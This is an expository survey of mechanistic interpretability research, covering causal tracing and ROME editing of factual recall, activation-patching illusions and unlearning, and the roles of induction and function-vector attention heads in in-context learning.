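Each of these tests started from a guess about what a head might encode, but an experimenter can use swap graphs to look for the variable without guessing first. The experimenter takes about a hundred prompts and, for every pair, runs the model on one prompt while giving the head its input from the other. If the output barely changes, the two prompts are interchangeable for that head. The experimenter then draws a graph with prompts as points and strong links between interchangeable prompts, and checks what the prompts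 in each cluster have in common.

For the name mover 9.9, the clusters matched the recipient's name almost perfectly, as its label predicts, except on some prompts where the object was a bone. There, something other than the recipient seems to matter. The method also found heads in GPT-2 small that encode the subject's gender, which the task does not obviously require, so a list of roles based on the task's logic would have missed them.

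However, a component can hold different values for inputs in the same cluster. If a program adds two numbers and reports only whether the sum is odd, all inputs with odd sums look interchangeable at the component that holds the sum, even when the sums differ. Comparing the model's full set of output probabilities makes such coincidences less likely.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how few heads are enough to change the model's answer. They paired prompts with opposite answers, copied the outputs of a set of heads at the last position from one prompt to the other, and counted a success when the model switched to the first prompt's answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time had three heads. This is consistent with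 the count of 26, because a sufficiency test at the last position finds only the heads through which the answer passes.

He and colleagues ran the same test on five models that share GPT-2 small's architecture and differ from one another only in their random starting point. All five solved the task at least 98.9 per cent of the time, and a single pair of heads was enough in each, whereas no pair is enough in GPT-2 small. That difference could come from training as well as from chance, because the five models were not trained in the same way as GPT-2 small. It also depends on the threshold the experimenters choose. At 95 per cent, some of the five needed three heads, and the number one model needed went from two to three and back during the second half of its training.

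## Where GPT models recall facts

GPT-2 small completes the John and Mary sentences by copying a name from the prompt. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to draw the association from its weights, because the answer is not in the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of this process, which traces the association to feed-forward blocks rather than attention heads. The paper treats a fact as a triple of subject (Space Needle), relation (is in downtown) and object (Seattle).

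### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching in the restoring direction, with noise in place of a second prompt:

1. Add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the model's token vectors. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
2. Restore the clean activation at one token and one layer, and record how much of the probability returns.
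3. Do this for every token and layer, average over many facts, and draw the results as a grid.

The quantity in each cell is the indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noisy, one activation restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

where $o$ is the right object. Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream worked well in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as it must, because the answer is about to come out there. It also worked at the last token of the subject, the "le" of "Needle", where a single restored state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points.

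To find what produced this second peak, they restored the outputs of single blocks. At the last subject token, the effect reached 6.6 points for feed-forward blocks and only 1.6 for attention blocks. They then restored early states while fixing the outputs of the later feed-forward blocks at that token to their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept it. Restoring an early state therefore helps because the middle feed-forward blocks then process it.

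Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle feed-forward blocks take in a representation of the subject and add its memorized properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

### The map under other measurements

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing with 145 pairs of prompts in which one subject replaces another, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. When they added noise to the subject, restoring adjacent feed-forward layers in windows of five gave a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. The peak almost disappeared when they swapped the subjects instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

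The score mattered too. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

By logit difference, the last subject token barely stands out, and with noise corruption it ranks below the middle tokens. Restoring several layers together also makes the peak sharper. With the original settings, noise corruption and probability as the metric, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers singly. Single layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15. Several layers may recall the fact jointly, or a wide window may simply keep corrupted information from entering between them.

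Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping because noise produces inputs that never appeared in training. Their evidence comes from the name task, where adding noise to the subject's second mention made the name movers split their attention between the recipient (0.26) and the subject (0.21) instead of clearly favouring the recipient. No ordinary prompt of this kind requires that pattern. Restoring the inhibition heads then recovered about half of the logit difference (0.49), compared with all of it (1.04) after a swap.

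That is a good reason to distrust noise corruption, but Zhang and Nanda do not call the factual peak an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak. The two corruptions also remove different information. Swapping one landmark for another, or one political leader for another, keeps the subject's category the same, so it cannot reveal a layer that only registers that category.

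Even with the original settings, the peak for a single fact shifts when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced "Paris" in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. Rewording also moved "Seattle" from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few prompts, hand-picked to demonstrate a tool. All five layers are in the middle of the network, which is consistent with the average result of Meng and colleagues, but the shifts are evidence against assigning a particular fact to a single layer.

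### Writing a fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues supplemented tracing with weight editing, reasoning that if a middle feed-forward block stores facts, it should be possible to change a fact by changing that block's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the block's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is what the block adds to the residual stream.

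To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor first computes a key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations for "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts. Next comes a search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it, while leaving the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" much as they were. The weights then change in one step:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

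Here $C$ is a matrix of statistics about the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and using it limits the disturbance to other memories. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added term is one column times one row, so the edit is called "rank one". On a test set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time after the edit.

Meng and colleagues took this success as confirmation that the middle feed-forward blocks store facts. That conclusion follows only if an edit would work less well where the fact is not stored.

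### Does the trace say where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that premise fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each one they ran causal tracing over the feed-forward layers, in windows of five. Separately, they used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers in turn, and scored the edit by

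$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

An edit that raises the false answer from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

Many facts traced to layers outside 4 to 9, the range that editors normally change. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. ROME at layer 6 still reached an average score of 99 per cent. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6 per cent, and the two together 94.8 per cent.

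These figures slightly overstate the case for the conclusion. ROME averaged above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so little difference between facts was left for tracing to predict, and the 94.7 per cent probably comes largely from the failures at layer 28. But the result also held where editing was harder. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems: inserting a false fact, restoring the answer the model gave under noise, erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the true answer to a noisy prompt. Layer choice explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 points more. The clearest gain came on the last of these problems, which has little practical use and which they had designed to resemble causal tracing.

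So an edit that works at a traced layer is very weak evidence that the fact was there, because it would probably have worked elsewhere. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. In their view, it shows where the model carries the information during a run, while editing depends on where an intervention can best change the output. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so a strong enough write in one layer may override what five or ten others have added. If so, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that the middle layers are interchangeable, but had not extended it to the whole network.

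How well tracing predicts editing success depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two in LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream it was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers well past the ones tracing identified. Three localisation methods agreed with one another on Dream, so a bad trace is unlikely to explain the low correlation. Some editing methods still choose layers by tracing. For example, *Moir* (2026) edits the seven adjacent layers with the largest total effect.

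### A patch that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offered a mechanism for the mismatch. It starts from a finer kind of patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are a component's activations on two prompts, patching from A into B along $v$ gives

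$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Patching along a direction $v$ can change the answer only if the prompts' activations differ along $v$ and later layers respond to changes along $v$. Makelov and colleagues noticed that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction, along which the prompts differ but to which later layers don't respond. The other is a dormant direction, which would affect the output if it changed but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the answer. Patching along their sum can, because the difference along the disconnected direction also shifts the activation along the dormant one.

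Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. For input $x$ the hidden units are $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The signal runs through the third unit, while the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but here the third unit is unchanged.

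Feed-forward blocks have ample room for this. In GPT-2 small, a block has 3,072 neurons and writes a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues returned to the name task and used gradient descent to find directions that carry the position of the repeated name. They searched in feed-forward block 8, which the circuit of Wang and colleagues does not use, and in the residual stream just after it. The middle column below gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. Above 100 per cent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

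| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in block 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole activation of block 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

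The direction in block 8 loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the entire block does nothing useful. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction in its neurons, with a stronger effect than before.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could turn "Paris" into "Rome", and the effect vanished once they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also showed that a ROME edit is approximately a patch of this kind. The edit adds a row that detects the subject in the neuron activations and a column that writes the new answer. The subject can affect a block's neurons whether or not the block normally uses that information. When they removed the disconnected part from their approximation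 of ROME, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. If ROME edits work this way, that would help explain why they succeed in layers that do not hold the fact.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the inventors of the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the directions as true findings about how the network represents things. They argue that activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

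They illustrate this with the three-unit network. The third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal, splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit. But this result depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length. Scaled back to length 1, as in the experiments of Makelov and colleagues, it gives 5. So does the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction of its hidden layer. The example is too small to settle the matter, and Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

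Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The direction in block 8 flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that changing one component out of several seldom flips an answer. Each factual direction came from a single pair of prompts and was not tested on other facts, and Wu and colleagues say that such a direction implements nothing more interesting than "return the other prompt's answer". This is a fair criticism if the factual directions are meant to show how GPT-2 XL represents places. It weakens the explanation of editing less, because ROME also writes one fact at a time.

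The dispute does not affect the result for block 8 as a whole. Swapping all of the block's activity does not help change the model's answer, so the effect of patching one direction inside it cannot be the block's ordinary contribution. Either the patch opens a route that the model does not use, or it separates two parts of the block that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that the second explanation is possible, but find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

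A case in *KnowledgeDebugger* fits the idea of a separate route. Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany, and converted the residual stream at every layer to a ranking of words. A word connected with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39 in the original model, whereas "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24 in the edited model.

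### Erasing facts

Localisation might matter more for removing what a model knows than for changing what it answers, which is a weaker goal. In machine unlearning, developers try to delete particular knowledge from a trained model, and the usual failure is that the knowledge resurfaces when the question format changes or after a little retraining. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) disputes the claim that localisation is useless for editing, arguing that the choice of localisation method matters. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to select the components that turn a fact into an answer, and fine-tuning only those components left the knowledge available through other question formats. Fine-tuning only the components that look the fact up made edits and deletions more robust.

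Nobody knows where a language model stores an ordinary fact, so localisation methods cannot be checked against a known answer. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They trained language models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal profiles, divided into six groups, and let each group's text update only its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They aimed to make the models forget three groups and keep the other three. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the answers well but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks brought the information back. A simple gradient-based method confined to the right weights erased the profiles and withstood the attacks.

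This is the best evidence so far that location matters for deletion, but it concerns facts that were deliberately stored in particular weights. Those weights were scattered at random through the model, not confined to any layer or head, and the profiles to be kept were deliberately stored elsewhere. In an ordinary model, the knowledge to delete and the knowledge to keep may overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models with less entangled representations gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining under all three algorithms tested. Knowing where the knowledge is stored would not by itself remove the overlap.

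### Patching weights instead of activations

A block that causal tracing picks out may still only pass on what earlier layers computed. *Weight Patching* tests for this with two models of the same architecture, a base model and a version trained further to have some ability. The input stays the same, and the experimenter copies the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model:

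$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

The score $F$ measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer matches a direction associated with the ability. A component that only relays a signal should score low, because its trained weights have no signal to relay in the base model.

The experiments covered instruction following, such as answering in capital letters, mainly in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Copying activations from the trained model picked out attention heads in the middle layers. Ablating a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them brought little of it back. Copying weights picked out neurons in early layers, and restoring these recovered much more. The early neurons behaved like a group with a threshold. Removing a fairly small set of them could make the behaviour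 collapse abruptly, though no single neuron accounted for it. Neurons in later layers acted more additively.

This is a warning about factual recall rather than a finding, because *Weight Patching* did not include the pair of models needed to test it, one that knows a fact and one that doesn't. The score also depends on finding a good direction to measure against, which worked for only six of the instruction types in the benchmark.

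### Roles that change during training

All these maps are of fully trained models. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked factual recall in OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, at 40 points during training and in its final state. They used 160 facts of ten kinds, such as capitals, company headquarters and film directors. For each token, they traced back from the output and kept the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold. They classed a head as general if it took part across all the tokens of the sentences, and as specific to a relation or a single fact if it took part only in producing the answers for that relation or fact.

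The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423. General heads were stable, with a 95 per cent chance of still being general at the next checkpoint. A head specific to one fact had a 48 per cent chance of keeping that role and a 29 per cent chance of dropping out altogether. The changes continued long after the model had learned the answers. The model reached 80 per cent accuracy on facts about places after about 104 billion tokens of training and on facts about people after about 293 billion, while the last of the 40 checkpoints came at 838 billion. Only about a fifth of the fact-specific heads were common to that checkpoint and the final model. Hakimi and colleagues present this as high turnover right up to the end of training, but more than two-thirds of the training took place between that checkpoint and the final model.

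The feed-forward blocks, where Meng and colleagues placed the facts, looked much steadier, and most remained general throughout. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may be partly an artefact. They used a threshold of 0.9 for these blocks and 0.1 for heads, and a block with thousands of neurons will tend to look general even if its neurons are changing roles. The turnover among heads has a similar weakness, because a head's fact-specific role depends on its part in producing the few tokens of one answer, so a small change in its contribution can give it the role or take it away. Hakimi and colleagues ablated nothing, so their counts show which heads contributed at each stage but not which of them the model needed.

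## The heads behind learning from examples in the prompt

A language model completes the John and Mary sentences by copying a name from the prompt, and it recalls the Space Needle's location from its weights. Some prompts require both. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo". The city comes from the weights, but only the examples indicate that the task is to name capitals. Researchers call this ability to infer a task from the prompt, without any change to the weights, in-context learning.

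Two kinds of attention head compete as the explanation. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Function-vector heads pass on a compact description of the task. Part of the dispute comes from the fact that "in-context learning" has two common measures. Few-shot accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly after a handful of worked examples. The token-loss difference measures how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on:

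$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss at position $t$ of ordinary text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads supply most of the in-context learning in large models. The basic mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again:

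1. A previous token head in an earlier layer has written, at every position, which token came just before. The position of "Dursley" therefore carries the information "preceded by Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for positions that carry this information, and its attention falls on "Dursley".
3. The head copies "Dursley" to the current position and raises its logit.

Olsson and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one last time and raised that token's logit. This rule works for any pair of tokens, so they tested for it on random tokens repeated in the same order. Copying can also make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once their induction heads had formed, because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

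Much of the evidence came from watching 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times higher at position 500 than at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. A one-layer model, which has no earlier layer to hold a previous token head, showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

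Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could match a position by the token before it, without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The researchers also ablated induction heads in small models, which removed almost all of the token-loss difference in those with only attention layers.

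The evidence for large models was weaker. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reported no ablations for its largest models and described the evidence there as correlational. It also offered another explanation for the timing, that the window may be when a model learns to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. The extrapolation was attractive because some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model matched patterns as well as exact tokens. One head, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word that should come next in meaning. Another, given lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number encodes the combination of categories, put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. If induction can be this loose, learning a task from examples might be a form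 of it.

### Function vectors

Copying cannot produce "Cairo" if the word is not in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry the task itself, in four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task $t$, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head $h$ $\bar a_h^{\,t}$.
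2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate anything, and run the model on these prompts.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. Average this rise over tasks and prompts, and keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest values.
4. Add up the averages of the chosen heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

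Step 3 is activation patching in the restoring direction, using an average instead of a single clean activation. The sum $v_t$ is the function vector. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues built it from 10 of the model's 448 heads and added it to the residual stream at layer 9, at the last position of a new prompt.

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 5.5 per cent of questions correctly across six tasks, and 57.5 per cent when the vector was added. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figure rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These percentages cover only questions that the model could answer after ten genuine examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of the word 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 per cent with it.

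The vector does not contain a list of answers. When Todd and colleagues multiplied such vectors by the model's output matrix, the plurals vector gave plural nouns, but the English-to-French vector gave nonsense. They also built a vector to match the hundred top-scoring tokens of the antonym vector, and it reached 4.8 per cent accuracy, against 48.2 per cent for the original.

This is good evidence that the selected heads carry enough information to start the task, but later parts of the network carry it out. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Google's Gemma 2-2B with abstract patterns such as ABA, in which the last item repeats the first. Without examples in the prompt, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. With nine later "retrieval" heads ablated, the same vector brought accuracy to only 13 per cent. Each head that writes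 the vector may also hold only part of the task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined addition with answers that are always one too high, and found heads that work like induction heads but write a function, "add one", instead of a token. Each head supplied a different piece of that function, and the pieces had to be summed to produce the whole.

### Separating the two kinds of head

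Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. The function-vector score is the rise in probability from step 3 above. For the induction score, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens. At each token's second occurrence, they measured how much attention the head paid to the token that had followed its first occurrence. They then divided the sum of these amounts by the head's total attention.

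The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. The scores were still correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

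As a control, Yin and Steinhardt skipped any head in the top 2 per cent for function vectors when they ablated induction heads, and any in the top 2 per cent for induction when they ablated function-vector heads. They replaced each ablated output with its average over tasks and tested the models on 19 tasks. Without the control, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. With it, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as much damage as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still did serious damage. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

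In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank as models grew. Both results can be true because the measures capture different abilities. Olsson and colleagues had shown that induction heads matter for predicting later tokens, and had expected this ability to correlate with few-shot learning on average.

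The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on few-shot prompts, while the induction score only measures where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on one set of tasks and ablated them on another, so the result does not depend on particular tasks, but a score based on causal effects will naturally predict causal effects better. This bias does not affect the claim that induction heads add nothing beyond random heads.

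That claim holds only for the few-shot tasks it was tested on. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models synthetic token sequences whose structure they had to pick up from the prompt. When the induction heads were set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

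How a model acquires its layers also affects how much it relies on induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Each applies 36 layers to its input. One had all its layers from the start, another began shallow and grew by duplicating blocks of layers, and the third ran one block twice in every pass. Ablating induction heads reduced few-shot performance and raised the loss on later tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, most strong induction heads came from heads that already showed the behaviour before they were copied. Function-vector heads remained important throughout, so the results show a larger role for induction heads in the grown and looped models but do not reverse Yin and Steinhardt's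 finding.

### Heads that change kind during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of seven Pythia models, an open family with public checkpoints from throughout training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. None of the final induction heads had a high function-vector score at any of the eight checkpoints.

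There are two conjectures about why some heads' induction scores fall during training. The first is that induction may be a stepping stone, a simpler mechanism that forms first and that some heads then replace with a better one. This fits the finding that few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. The second is that the heads may be polysemantic and do induction alongside other work, so their induction scores fall as their attention spreads. The ablations count against this, because function-vector heads with low induction scores mattered a great deal.

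Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether induction has to come first. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they left out the loss on every token the model could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair of tokens, which excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens. After training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent below that of the normally trained one, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads.

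On 34 tasks that ask for new answers, such as naming capitals, the two models performed about equally well, with 19.5 per cent accuracy for the altered model and 20.6 per cent for the normal one. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts where this happened, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal one 15.1 per cent. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model and still mattered. Learning tasks from examples therefore does not require a sharp rise in induction. However, the altered model kept some induction heads, so a weaker version of the stepping-stone idea remains possible. The main results also come from only one training run of each kind, and accuracy was low throughout.

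### Writers and cancellers

Todd and colleagues kept heads that raise the probability of the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for effects in both directions. The prompts, given to Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, contain four labelled pairs of digits and a fifth pair to label:

3,5,A  1,2,B  4,5,A  2,3,B  6,3,

Here the hidden rule is "A if the sum exceeds 7", so the answer is A. The "hierarchical" rules compare the digits with a threshold or with each other, and the "modular" rules test whether the digits' sum is divisible by a given number.

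Wang first shortlisted heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, together with those whose direct contribution was largest. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules. With $R$ as the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, each head received the score

$$d_h = \text{mean}\left[\frac{R_h^{\text{direct}} - R^{\text{corrupted}}}{R^{\text{clean}} - R^{\text{corrupted}}}\right]$$

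where $R_h^{\text{direct}}$ is the value after an intervention on the head's direct path to the output. A score of 0.2 means that the head alone moves the answer a fifth of the way towards the clean result, and −0.2 means that it moves the answer as far in the opposite direction. Wang called heads that scored at least 0.05 writers and those at or below −0.05 cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and rule family there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each rule family in which it qualified.

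Ablations on 500 new prompts per combination matched the labels. Zeroing the cancellers raised $R$ by 0.13 to 0.29 and accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while zeroing the writers lowered $R$ by 0.25 to 0.99. In the 410-million-parameter model on hierarchical rules, zeroing the writers changed $R$ by −0.25 and zeroing the cancellers changed it by +0.29. Zeroing both left $R$ almost unchanged, so ablating only the whole set would have suggested that these heads had no effect.

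Ranking heads by the size of their ablation effect, ignoring its sign, does not identify a consistent role. On hierarchical rules, the 20 heads with the largest effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. On modular rules, they included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers.

These models barely solved the tasks even before ablation, with accuracy between 54.6 and 60.8 per cent when there were two possible labels. Accuracy also depended on what replaced the writers' output. Using their average output instead of zero raised accuracy on modular rules, although it still lowered $R$. The effects on $R$ are firmer than those on accuracy. Wang also notes that the heads were selected differently than in Todd and colleagues' work, and did not test how much the two sets overlap, so the cancellers may never contribute to a standard function vector.

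### One head on four tasks

Head 4 of layer 11 (L11.H4) is the clearest canceller in the 410-million-parameter model. Nearly all of its negative contribution comes from what it reads at the labels of the examples. When Wang kept the head's attention weights fixed but shuffled which position supplied which content, the negative contribution fell by 82 per cent on hierarchical rules and 52 per cent on modular ones, so the opposition depends on the content of the examples and is not a constant push against some answer. Wang then ablated the same head on two vocabulary tasks.

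| Task | What Wang measured | Result for L11.H4 | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical rules | $d_h$, as a percentage | −22.1 | Opposes the right answer |
| Modular rules | $d_h$, as a percentage | −19.0 | Opposes the right answer |
| Antonyms | Change in the right answer's logit after zero ablation | −0.069 | Supports the right answer |
| Country to capital | Change in the right answer's logit after zero ablation | −0.005 | No clear effect |

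Removing the head reduces support for the right answer on antonyms, so the head was helping there. A researcher who had studied only the digit rules would have labelled it a canceller, and one who had studied only capitals would have ignored it.

However, the rows of the table differ in both task and measure, as Wang acknowledges. For the digit rules, the measure is the head's direct effect on the difference between two labels. For the vocabulary tasks, it is the head's total effect on the logit of one answer, including any response by later layers. A head that raised every candidate answer equally would score zero on the first measure but look helpful on the second.

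The cancellers are easier to compare as a group, because Wang measured them the same way on both vocabulary tasks. Ablating those found on hierarchical rules lowered the logit of the right antonym by 1.56 but raised the logit of the right capital by at least 0.14, so the same heads support the right antonym and oppose the right capital. L11.H4 accounts for little of this on its own, so neither the group's role nor the head's can be inferred from the other.

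### Steering with a vector that cannot be read

A function vector's ability to start a task does not guarantee that an observer can find the answer inside the model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared starting a task with reading out the answer on 12 tasks in six models with at most 8 or 9 billion parameters. Nadaf made the vectors by subtracting the average residual stream on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with correct examples, rather than by summing head outputs. To read the model's state, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there.

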